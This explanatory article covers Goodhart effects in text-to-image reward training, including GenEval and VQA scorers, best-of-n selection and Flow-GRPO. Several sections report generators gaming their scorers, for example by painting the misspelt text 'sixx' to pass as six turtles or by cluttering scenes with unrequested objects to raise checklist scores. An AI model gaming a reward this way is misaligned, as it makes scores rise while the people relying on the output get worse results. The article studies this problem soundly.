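# Measuring Goodhart effects in image generators trained on compositional rewards

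## What is being optimized, and how a score can part from its goal

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. After the main training, developers often tune the model with rewards. Another program scores the model's pictures, and the tuning makes high-scoring pictures more common. The score stands in for what people want from the picture. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that such a stand-in becomes less reliable once somebody optimizes it. The effect is easy to observe in image generators because anyone can look at a picture and count what is in it.

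Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, found this effect when they tuned Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, on prompts of the form "n animals", where n is a number. One picture shows eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas". The generator had learned to produce lettering that the scorer treated as the number six, rather than to draw six turtles.

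To compute the reward, LLaVA, a vision-language model (one that takes a picture and a question and writes an answer), first described the picture. For general prompts, the question was "what is happening in this image?". A text-comparison measure called BERTScore then compared the description with the prompt. Black and colleagues used its recall variant, which rates how much of the prompt's meaning appears in the description. Neither step counts the turtles in the picture, so a description containing "six turtles" scores high regardless of what the picture shows. LLaVA's descriptions also depend on writing in the picture, not just the things drawn there. Researchers call lettering that misleads a vision model in this way a typographic attack, though here it was unplanned.

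The evidence consists of example pictures, and Black and colleagues did not measure how often the lettering appeared. Elsewhere in their work, they avoided the worst results by choosing the last saved version of each model before its pictures deteriorated, which they judged by eye. They report on the project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that training for long enough destroyed all meaningful image content with every reward they tried.

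### One round of reward training

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps (50 in these experiments), using the prompt to guide each one. Every step includes a random draw, so one prompt can lead to many different pictures, and reward training uses this variety.

In each training round, the generator makes several pictures for each prompt. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) drew 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts at every training step. The scorer gives each picture a score, which the training program compares with the average for the same prompt. The program then adjusts the generator to make above-average pictures more likely and below-average ones less likely. The next round samples from the adjusted generator.

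Suppose four pictures for "six turtles" score 0.60, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.73, and the last one also contains letter-like marks. The fourth score is 0.09 above the average of 0.64 and the other three are below it, so the adjustment favours whatever set the fourth picture apart. If the marks caused the higher score, they will be slightly more common in the next round and then become slightly more legible.

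In the simplest version of the method that Black and colleagues used, the direction of the adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0,c)\right]$$

Here c is the prompt, x_t is the picture with t denoising steps left, x_0 is the finished picture, θ represents the generator's parameters, and r is the reward after subtracting the prompt's average and dividing by its spread. The gradient term is the direction of change in θ that makes a given denoising step more probable, and r multiplies it. Newer methods compute the adjustment differently but keep the cycle of sampling, scoring and adjusting.

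This formula uses only the numerical value of the reward, so a picture that scores 0.73 for six well-drawn turtles has the same weight in training as one that scores 0.73 for the word "sixx".

### A detector reward: how GenEval scores a picture

Compositional prompts specify objects and their number, colour or position, which allows a more direct check than comparing texts. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced such a check, using an object detector and a colour classifier. Its 553 prompts are all made from templates and the names of 80 everyday objects. The benchmark was first used to compare finished generators, and developers now also train on its score. Rewards computed from the objects, boxes and colours that vision models find are called detector rewards.

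To score a picture made from the prompt "a photo of a bench left of a bear", GenEval uses a detector, a network called Mask2Former, to list the objects in the picture. Each entry has a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, a rectangular box around the object, and a mask that marks the object's pixels. GenEval discards every entry with a confidence below 0.3. If no bench or no bear remains, the picture fails.

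GenEval then works out position from the boxes. Write x for the horizontal coordinate of a box's centre and w for its width. The bench counts as left of the bear if

$$x_{\text{bench}} < x_{\text{bear}} - 0.1\,(w_{\text{bench}} + w_{\text{bear}})$$

If the bench's box is 200 pixels wide with its centre at 150, and the bear's is 160 wide with its centre at 340, the centres are 190 pixels apart and the picture easily passes the required margin of 36. If the bear's centre were at 180, the centres would be only 30 pixels apart and the picture would fail. The margin exists because generators often draw objects that overlap or merge, and people do not see one of two merged objects as being to the left of the other.

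A prompt such as "a photo of a green bench" triggers GenEval's colour check. GenEval crops the picture to the bench's box and paints everything outside the mask grey. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture and a text match, then compares the crop with short texts, each naming one of ten colours. The picture passes the colour check only if green is the best match.

GenEval scores counting prompts with the detector alone. Mask2Former tends to return extra low-confidence boxes when an image contains several objects of one kind, so GenEval raises the confidence threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 for these prompts. If the prompt asks for four benches, the image passes only if exactly four bench boxes remain above the threshold.

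A picture scores 1 if every element passes and 0 otherwise. To compute a benchmark result, Ghosh and colleagues generate four pictures per prompt, average the scores within each of six kinds of prompt, and then average the six results. They report 83% agreement with human annotators and describe typical errors. The detector can merge overlapping objects of the same kind into one box. A mask can include the holes in an object, so the background colour counts as part of the object's colour. The detector also makes errors on clip art because it was trained mostly on photographs.

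The rules themselves leave other gaps. Except in the counting prompts, they set no upper limit on the number of objects, so a picture with three books and two laptops satisfies the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop". They also don't cover realism, style or background.

### A VQA reward: one question or many

GenEval's 80 object names cover only a small part of what people ask for. A visual question answering (VQA) reward works with any prompt, because a vision-language model answers questions about the image and the reward is computed from its answers. Designers can ask one question about each element of the prompt or a single question about the whole prompt.

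*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scores a picture element by element. For "A photo of three dogs", a language model first lists the elements photo, three and dogs, then writes two questions for each. For "three", it writes "are there three dogs?", with the choices yes and no, and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1 to 4. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and any question on which the two models' answers differ is dropped. A VQA model then answers the remaining questions from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the prompt. If all six questions remain and the picture shows two dogs, an accurate VQA model's answers to the two questions about number won't match, and the picture scores 4/6, or about 0.67.

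*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) replaced the list with a single question: "Does this figure show 'A photo of three dogs'? Please answer yes or no." Its score, VQAScore, is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "Yes". The score has no breakdown, so a low value does not show whether the number, the animal or something else was wrong.

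Lin and colleagues object to splitting prompts because the pieces can lose their meaning. For a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, a splitting method produced the question "is the someone happy?", which doesn't specify which person should be happy. But a single question about the whole prompt can miss a small error when the prompt is long. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs using the same vision-language model for both. The first three columns below give the rank correlation with human ratings on three collections of pictures, and the last gives accuracy on a test of prompts with negations.

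| Scoring method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question on the whole prompt | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7% |
| One question per element, "yes" expected | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1% |

Neither design is better in every case. The collapse on negation happens because later per-element methods treat "yes" as the right answer to every question. If the prompt is "a street without cars" and the question is "are there cars?", a correct picture gets a lower score. This error is more serious in a reward than in a benchmark, because the generator would be rewarded for adding cars. Ramos and colleagues fixed it by having the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt, and scoring the agreement between the two answers.

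Both designs rely on a vision-language model to read the picture, as the turtle reward did. Asking "how many turtles are there?" directly makes the task more specific but does not by itself stop the model from taking the answer from a written caption.

### Proxy, gold measure and distance

A proxy reward is an automatic score that training pushes up. GenEval's verdict, a VQA score and the LLaVA comparison all become proxy rewards when a developer trains on them. The gold measure is the best available measure of what the developer wants. Ideally it is human judgement, but that is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models, using a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller reward models as proxies. The gold measure can therefore differ between studies, and a study's results depend on which one it used.

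A held-out evaluator is a scorer that researchers used neither to train the generator nor to choose its checkpoint, the saved version they report. Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2, a recent open image model, had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash compare five checkpoints of each run with the untuned model, and reported the checkpoint that did best. Gemini did not score pictures during training, but it was not held out, because they had used it to help filter the training prompts and to choose the checkpoint. Their second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was held out. When they tuned the generator only on their own model of human preferences, Gemini preferred the tuned pictures in 50.7% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 41.7%. Selecting checkpoints with Gemini may explain part of that gap, but not all of it, because automatic judges also differ in which pictures they prefer. When the reward was PickScore, a public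 preference model, GPT-5.4 preferred the tuned pictures more often than Gemini did, at 51.7% against 46.1%.

The gold measure was Arena, a public site where people vote between two pictures without knowing which model made which. The final version of FLUX.2, tuned on several rewards together, had a rating of about 1,202 there, up from 1,133.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold measure falls. Ban and colleagues describe this happening when FLUX.2 was optimized for either preference reward alone. The reward kept climbing while picture quality levelled off and then declined. Reward hacking is narrower, and means gaining proxy reward through the scorer's errors or omissions while doing worse on the real goal. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it for image generators by its symptom, which is that scores go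 up while people judge the pictures to be worse.

Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on deliberately distorted rewards in small simulated worlds where the true reward could be computed exactly. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of their experiments. That figure depends on the worlds and distortions they sampled, so it can't be used as an estimate for image generators, but it shows that researchers need to measure a decline rather than assume it.

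To follow such a course, researchers need some record of how far training has gone. Many use the KL divergence, a measure of how far the tuned model's output distribution has moved from the original's:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model π has moved from the original model. It is the average, over pictures x drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between x's probability under π and its probability under the original. It is zero if nothing has changed and large when the tuned model often makes pictures that the original almost never made. In a diffusion model whose steps are Gaussian draws with a fixed spread, each step contributes the squared distance between the two models' predicted means, divided by twice the variance, and the contributions add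 up along the path from noise to picture.

The simplest kind of optimization is best-of-n selection, which samples n pictures from the unchanged generator and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues compute its KL divergence from the original generator as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for the best of 4 and about 5.9 for the best of 1,000. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n selection for a similar gain in reward. Many training recipes include a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving away from the original. Black and colleagues did not use one when they compared their method with a rival that did.

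That test included an early held-out check. The generator was trained on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, and its pictures were also scored with a separate predictor of aesthetic quality. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 reward queries. The pictures were therefore getting worse in some respect, but the drop doesn't show whether they still contained four wolves, because the aesthetic predictor doesn't measure the number of objects.

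### Three ways a score can mislead

Charles Goodhart made the remark behind the law in 1975, about monetary policy. Keith Hoskin later reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern popularized the version "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Of the mechanisms they describe, selection on noise and movement into unfamiliar territory matter most for image rewards. A score can also omit a quality. Gao and colleagues treat omission as a form of the unfamiliar-territory problem, but for image rewards it helps to separate the two. A more accurate scorer would fix errors in unfamiliar territory but would not add the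 missing quality.

**Random error that selection favours.** Suppose somebody samples sixteen pictures for "a photo of four benches" and keeps the one in which the detector is most confident. The confidence depends on whether the benches are right, and also on accidents of shadow and texture. The winner will tend to be lucky as well as good. In the simplest model the score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z with mean zero. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of a picture with score s is

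$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=\mathbb{E}[X]+(s-\mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the variance of quality is three times that of the error, a picture that scores 2 points above average is on average 1.5 points better. The score overstates the improvement, but a higher score still means a better picture on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that error of this type cannot by itself make the gold measure fall. This conclusion depends on very large errors being rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when the gap between measure and goal has a long-tailed distribution, optimizing the measure can harm the goal. Repeated training also differs from a single selection, because a chance shadow that raises the score in one picture and lowers it in the next gives the generator nothing stable to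 learn.

Some scoring errors appear only on unusual images, as with the turtles. LLaVA may describe nearly all of the original generator's pictures well enough, because few of them have misspelt numbers floating above the animals. Training then shifts the generator towards pictures that the scorer rates too highly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than selection on noise, since behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range. A scorer's agreement with people on an untuned model's pictures is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on the tuned model's pictures. In a milder case, another experiment by Black and colleagues used prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", and nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like. They suggest that the generator's original training data may have linked such scenes with cartoons, or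 that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found high-scoring but unrealistic artifacts under every type of reward it examined.

**A score can omit a quality that matters.** GenEval passes a picture of three books and two laptops for "a photo of a book and a laptop" because its rule only requires at least one of each. Even a perfect detector would pass it. Ban and colleagues give a current example from a generator they trained on a preference reward and a checklist of requested elements. The prompt called for children's toys only as ghostly shapes in the steam above a cup of tea, but the tuned generator also put a solid wooden toy horse on the table. They suggest that extra objects make the requested concepts easier to recognize, which raises the checklist score but clutters the picture.

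When a score leaves something out, a second measure is needed, and it can have unwanted effects too. Ban and colleagues added a second checklist to penalize unrequested content. Applying it to every prompt removed harmless background detail, in one case leaving a plain white background. Restricting it to prompts that demanded strict adherence worked better. Gemini picked the tuned pictures in 64.2% of comparisons with this restriction, against 60.5% with the checklist always on and 58.9% without it. These figures come from single training runs, and Gemini was also the judge used to choose the checkpoints.

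The cause of a failure is not always clear. When Ban and colleagues examined 205 pictures on which their best early version of FLUX.2 had failed, one of two recurring faults was garbled text that nobody had requested, such as writing on a napkin. The preference reward may have scored pictures higher for such text, or the text may have barely affected the score. Whatever the cause, the results depended heavily on how they used a text detector to correct the fault. When text-free pictures earned a bonus, the tuned model won only 52.6% of the comparisons judged by Gemini. It won 63.5% when the detector could only cancel the preference reward for pictures with garbled text. They chose the second arrangement so that avoiding text would not become another score for the generator to maximize.

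## Reward models checked against 27,500 human-labelled images

Training on a preference model makes sense only if the model ranks pictures roughly as people do. In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) measured how closely four reward models meet this condition, then used the same models to select pictures and to tune a generator. They used human judgement as the gold measure.

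The TIA2 benchmark contains 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images for each of 550 prompts. Its counting set has 150 prompts that ask for one to six objects of a single kind, such as "three deer". Its composition set has 300 prompts that ask for two different objects, such as "a cat and a dog". Both sets use the same 25 kinds of object. The other 100 prompts come from existing collections and cover features such as style, lettering and spatial relations.

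Three annotators labelled each picture good or bad, and the majority vote set the final label. Their instructions were to judge how well the picture matched the prompt, and to mark it down for poor quality only if the quality affected the match. A "good" label is therefore weak evidence that a picture is attractive. Of the counting pictures, 43% were labelled good, as were 39% of the composition pictures.

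### How well the scores matched the labels

Of the four reward models, CLIP and the vision-language model BLIP-2 had only general training on images and text, while ImageReward and PickScore were further trained on human preferences.

Kim and colleagues mainly measured agreement with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen good picture scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt, so a scorer that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The table also gives the average precision over the five top-scoring pictures (AP@5), which is high when most of those five are good. Both figures are averages over prompts, excluding those where all the labels were the same.

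| Reward model | Counting, AUROC | Counting, AP@5 | Composition, AUROC | Composition, AP@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.595 | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.737 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.565 | 0.570 | 0.613 | 0.579 |
| ImageReward | 0.657 | 0.611 | 0.774 | 0.785 |
| PickScore | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.785 | 0.848 |

All four models did worst on counting, and their averages don't show how quickly they get worse as the number of objects rises. Averaging Kim and colleagues' results for individual prompts gives PickScore an AUROC of 0.87 on prompts for two objects and 0.59 on prompts for six. ImageReward falls from 0.84 to 0.51, so at six objects its score carries almost no information about whether the picture is right. On the prompt for six airplanes, ImageReward's AUROC was 0.14, so incorrect pictures usually scored higher than correct ones.

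A scorer with a high AUROC can still be a poor reward. For example, a scorer might rank 50 pictures, 20 of them good, by putting two bad ones first, then all the good ones, then the remaining bad ones. It would order 560 of the 600 possible pairs of a good and a bad picture correctly, for an AUROC of 0.93, but anyone who kept the top picture would get a bad one. AUROC gives equal weight to mistakes anywhere in the ranking, whereas optimization favors the highest scores, so errors at the top do the most damage. In the table, ImageReward has a clearly higher AUROC than CLIP on counting but a slightly lower AP@5.

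### Best-of-n selection as optimization pressure

Best-of-n selection leaves the generator unchanged, so any fault in the result comes from the reward model or from the limits of what the generator can draw. A larger n puts more optimization pressure on the reward model.

The formula that Gao and colleagues use for the KL divergence of this selection follows from a short calculation. Let p(x) be the probability of picture x under the original generator, and U(x) the share of that generator's pictures that score lower than x. For x to win, one of the n draws must be x and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The distribution of winners is therefore

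$$p_n(x)=n\,p(x)\,U(x)^{n-1}$$

and its divergence from p is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_n\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_n}\left[\ln n+(n-1)\ln U(x)\right]=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because U for the winner behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/n. Kim and colleagues used n = 16, 64 and 256, which correspond to 1.84, 3.17 and 4.55 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Sampling 256 pictures instead of 16 therefore adds only about 2.7 nats.

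The formula assumes independent draws and no tied scores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. Ties matter for compositional rewards because a check like GenEval's returns only pass or fail. If a quarter of the pictures pass and the winner is picked at random from those that pass, the divergence cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, even at n = 256.

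Kim and colleagues ran the selection on 90 prompts, 30 from each part of the benchmark. In their examples, the pictures that BLIP-2 selected got worse as n grew. Some of ImageReward's choices showed objects that were only partly visible, and some of CLIP's became less realistic at higher n. These examples are only illustrative, as are the turtle pictures from Black and colleagues. Annotators compared different reward models' choices at the same n, so the results don't show whether people found the choices at n = 256 worse than those at n = 16.

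A simple model shows what to expect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a checker that accepts a correct candidate with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, after which the system submits a random accepted candidate. If a single candidate is correct with probability p, the success rate after N candidates is

$$S_N=\frac{\tau p}{\tau p+f(1-p)}\left[1-\left(1-\tau p-f(1-p)\right)^N\right]$$

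Suppose a fifth of the pictures are correct, and the checker accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. As the number of pictures grows, success rises towards a limit of 69%, because some of the accepted pictures are wrong. With 16 pictures, success is already almost 69%, while a perfect checker would reach 97%.

Success levels off in this model but never falls, because every accepted picture has an equal chance of being chosen. If the highest-scoring picture is kept instead, the result depends increasingly on the very top of the score range as n grows, and success declines if bad pictures are more common there than slightly lower down.

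### Comparing the prompt with its near misses

Kim and colleagues proposed a correction called TextNorm. It scores the picture against the prompt and also against several texts that look similar but mean something else. For "a photo of two dogs", these could include "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". Simple rules can write the alternatives for counting prompts, and GPT-4 wrote them for more complicated ones. The adjusted reward is

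$$r^X(x_0,y)=\frac{\exp(r(x_0,y)/\tau)}{\exp(r(x_0,y)/\tau)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\exp(r(x_j,y)/\tau)}$$

where y is the picture, x₀ the prompt and x₁ to x_m the alternatives. Here τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the formula separates the scores. The adjusted reward is high only if the picture fits the prompt clearly better than it fits the alternatives.

Kim and colleagues show the effect with ImageReward scores for two pictures. The first scored 1.750 for "a deer and an orange", 1.454 for "a deer-like orange", 1.023 for "an orange-like deer", 0.867 for "a deer and two oranges" and −0.028 for "a deer". The second scored 0.377 for the full prompt and 1.097 for "a deer" alone. Setting τ to 1 for illustration gives adjusted rewards of 0.36 for the first picture and 0.20 for the second. A picture that fitted all five texts equally well would also get 0.20.

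The version of TextNorm that Kim and colleagues tested also combined ImageReward with PickScore. On counting, it reached an AUROC of 0.807 and an AP@5 of 0.877, compared with 0.731 and 0.711 for PickScore, the best single model. More of the gain came from combining the models than from the contrasting texts. Over the whole benchmark, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Adding contrasting texts written by a language model raised it to 0.780, and adding the second reward model raised it to 0.822. With random contrasting texts it fell to 0.641, so the choice of texts matters. Kim and colleagues also tuned the temperature and one other setting on the benchmark's labels, so these results somewhat favour TextNorm.

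### What people saw after fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 of the prompts, ten from each set, in two ways. In the supervised version, the generator made 100 pictures per prompt and then trained on the ten with the highest rewards. The second version used the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues. In both, they kept the checkpoint at which the most pictures outscored the original generator's on the training reward, taking the earliest if several tied. A poor reward model could therefore harm both the training and the choice of checkpoint.

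Three annotators compared 60 sets of four pictures. After supervised tuning, the TextNorm model won about twice as many comparisons as it lost for matching the prompt, against each of the original generator and the versions tuned on ImageReward and PickScore. Its image quality was similar or slightly better. Reinforcement learning produced a larger advantage in matching the prompt but reduced image quality.

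Kim and colleagues suspect that the labels caused this loss. They had adjusted TextNorm to labels that mostly ignored quality, and reinforcement learning, as the stronger optimizer, may have improved the match between image and text at the expense of quality. The formula may also have contributed. If a sharper or more attractive picture raises the reward for every text by the same amount, that amount cancels out of the fraction. TextNorm would then remove part of the reward that an ordinary preference model gives for general attractiveness, even while making the reward more accurate about content.

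The study shows that optimizing a reward model closer to human labels gave better results, at least on the quality the labels measured. It doesn't show where overoptimization begins, because people judged only one checkpoint from each run. Gao and colleagues plotted such curves for language models, using another model's scores in place of human ratings. The fine-tuning in this study covered only 30 prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1 dates from 2022, and newer generators make different mistakes, so a reward model's accuracy on its images may not carry over to theirs.

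### Searching with one score and checking with another

*Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) repeats the selection experiment on a stronger generator, FLUX.1-dev, using one scorer to select images and others to grade them. Selecting for predicted aesthetic quality raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore, a measure of how well image and text match, from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting for CLIPScore raised CLIPScore and lowered the aesthetic score. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. In both cases, however, the average grade from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rose by almost two points out of 100. Because that grade also covers originality and emotional resonance, it can rise even if fewer images follow the prompt.

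In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) varied the number of candidates generated by Infinity, a model that builds a picture from coarse to fine. The table shows the results on 200 prompts when they kept the picture with the highest aesthetic score. The KL values come from the formula above.

| Pictures per prompt | KL (nats) | Aesthetic score (used to select) | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
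|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 54 | 3.01 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 195 | 4.28 | 7.08 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 390 | 4.97 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Most of the drop in the other two scores had happened by 54 pictures, and they barely changed after that while the aesthetic score kept rising. Ma and colleagues suggest that the damage stays small because selection doesn't alter the generator, so every selected picture is one the generator could have produced anyway.

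The right scorer also depends on the task. Riise and colleagues used different scorers to pick the best of 195 images on a compositional benchmark with its own evaluators. Selecting with ImageReward raised the counting score from 0.54 to 0.61, and selecting with the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision raised it to 0.62. For spatial relations, ImageReward raised the score only from 0.26 to 0.27, while LLaVA-OneVision raised it to 0.36. Selecting with the aesthetic score left counting unchanged and lowered the spatial score to 0.23.

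Other methods follow the gradient of the reward to adjust the random noise from which a picture starts. This can lead to pictures that the generator would hardly ever make by chance. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows an existing method of this kind raising the aesthetic score for "generate an image of a fly" until the picture no longer contained a fly. When the reward was darkness, the pictures went almost black. That method limited how far the noise could move, but a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. *MIRA* instead penalizes an estimate of the KL divergence between the pictures themselves. Its pictures scored lower on the aesthetic reward, but people preferred them in 80.3% of direct comparisons with the older method.

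Stronger search doesn't always end this way. In *CARINOX*, Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues (2025) optimized the noise from five starting points to increase the sum of four rewards, then kept the best result. They chose the four rewards by comparing twelve scorers with human ratings. No scorer was best for every kind of prompt, and CLIPScore never ranked in the top three. People then rated the output for 200 prompts on a scale from 0 to 3. With SD-Turbo as the generator, the average rating for counting prompts, rescaled to 0–1, rose from 0.45 to 0.71. The automatic benchmark scores levelled off after about 50 optimization steps, and some then dipped slightly.

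Selection can also mislead the second evaluator, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 398 compositional prompts. A vision-language model picked the best of 16 pictures, and each selected picture was compared with one from a version of the generator tuned by reinforcement learning on GenEval. In a first check, people rated the selected pictures correct less often than the tuned generator's, by 5.5 percentage points. On the same pictures, the gap was almost twice as large with a detector-based judge, and there was no gap with a judge based on a different vision-language model.

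The detector wrongly rejected more correct pictures from the untuned generator than from the tuned one. The vision-language judge accepted too many of the incorrect pictures that the picker chose. The judge was a separate model and played no part in the selection, but both were vision-language models built on Qwen3 language models, and they tended to be wrong about the same pictures.

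## Flow-GRPO: one GenEval score, two very different sets of images

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so it can move the images much further towards what the reward favours than best-of-n selection can. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's own checks, raising the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. Versions trained with and without a KL penalty both reached 0.95, but the one without the penalty scored far lower on image quality.

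### Putting chance into the sampler

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a flow-matching model. It moves from noise to picture along a path, with time t running from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture). At each point a network predicts a velocity, the difference between the noise and the picture, and the sampler takes a small step against it. Only the starting noise is random, so the steps that follow are fixed. Reward training of the kind that Black and colleagues used needs random steps, because it works by raising or lowering their probabilities.

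Liu and colleagues therefore add noise to every step:

$$x_{\text{next}}=x_t-\Delta t\left(v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat n\right)+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \hat n=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$$

Here x_t is the partly noisy picture, x_next the picture one step later, Δt the length of the step, v_θ the velocity predicted by the network with parameters θ, σ_t the strength of the added noise, and ε a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The term n̂ is the network's estimate of the noise already in the picture. The step removes slightly more of that noise than usual and adds new noise to replace it. With small enough steps, the distribution of pictures at each time is the same as under the original sampler, but each step is now a Gaussian draw with a known probability.

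Sampling is the slow part of this training, so Liu and colleagues use far fewer steps for training images than for final ones. According to the *Flow-GRPO* slides, training on ten-step images is enough to improve forty-step images.

### Partial credit for a wrong count

GenEval as a benchmark gives each picture a pass or a fail. The training reward uses the same detector but is more gradual. For counting prompts it is

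$$r=1-\frac{|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where N_ref is the number of objects in the prompt and N_gen the number the detector finds. For "a photo of four giraffes", a picture with four detected giraffes earns 1, a picture with three or five earns 0.75, and one with two or six earns 0.5. For colour and position prompts, a picture earns part of the reward if the number of objects is right and the rest if the colour or position is right as well.

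The generator makes 24 pictures for each prompt, and the training program compares them with one another. This is the "group relative" part of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method first used on language models. The advantage of picture i, which replaces the raw reward in training, is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where R_i is the picture's reward, G is the number of pictures in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. As in the training round described earlier, above-average pictures become more likely, but the program caps how much any picture can change a step's probability in one update.

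Suppose a group has only four pictures for "four giraffes", showing four, three, five and two giraffes. The rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A pass-or-fail reward would give the last three pictures the same score. If none of the pictures showed four giraffes, it would give them all zero and the group would provide no training signal, whereas with partial credit a picture of three giraffes would still get a higher reward than a picture of two.

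When the generator is nearly always right, dividing by the standard deviation can make a small error count as much as a large one. Suppose 23 of 24 pictures score 1 and the detector misses one giraffe in the other. That picture's advantage is −4.8, the same as if it had contained no giraffes. A single detector mistake can therefore have a large effect on training. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025), which shares several authors with Flow-GRPO, tried leaving the division out. In runs of 2,000 steps without a KL penalty, the GenEval score was almost the same (0.94 against 0.95) and ImageReward rose from 0.73 to 0.79. The untuned model's ImageReward was 0.83, so the change recovered only part of the loss.

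### The penalty at each step

At each of these Gaussian steps, the KL divergence between the tuned model and the original is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\lVert\bar{x}_\theta-\bar{x}_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}=k_t\,\lVert v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2,\qquad k_t=\frac{\Delta t}{8}\left(\frac{2}{\sigma_t}+\sigma_t\,\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^{2}$$

Here π_θ and π_ref are the step distributions of the tuned and original models, and x̄_θ and x̄_ref are their means. The velocities v_θ and v_ref are the two networks' predictions for the same noisy image, and double bars denote vector length. The training program multiplies this quantity by a coefficient β and subtracts it from the objective. In practice, it runs the original network alongside the tuned one and penalizes the squared difference between their predictions.

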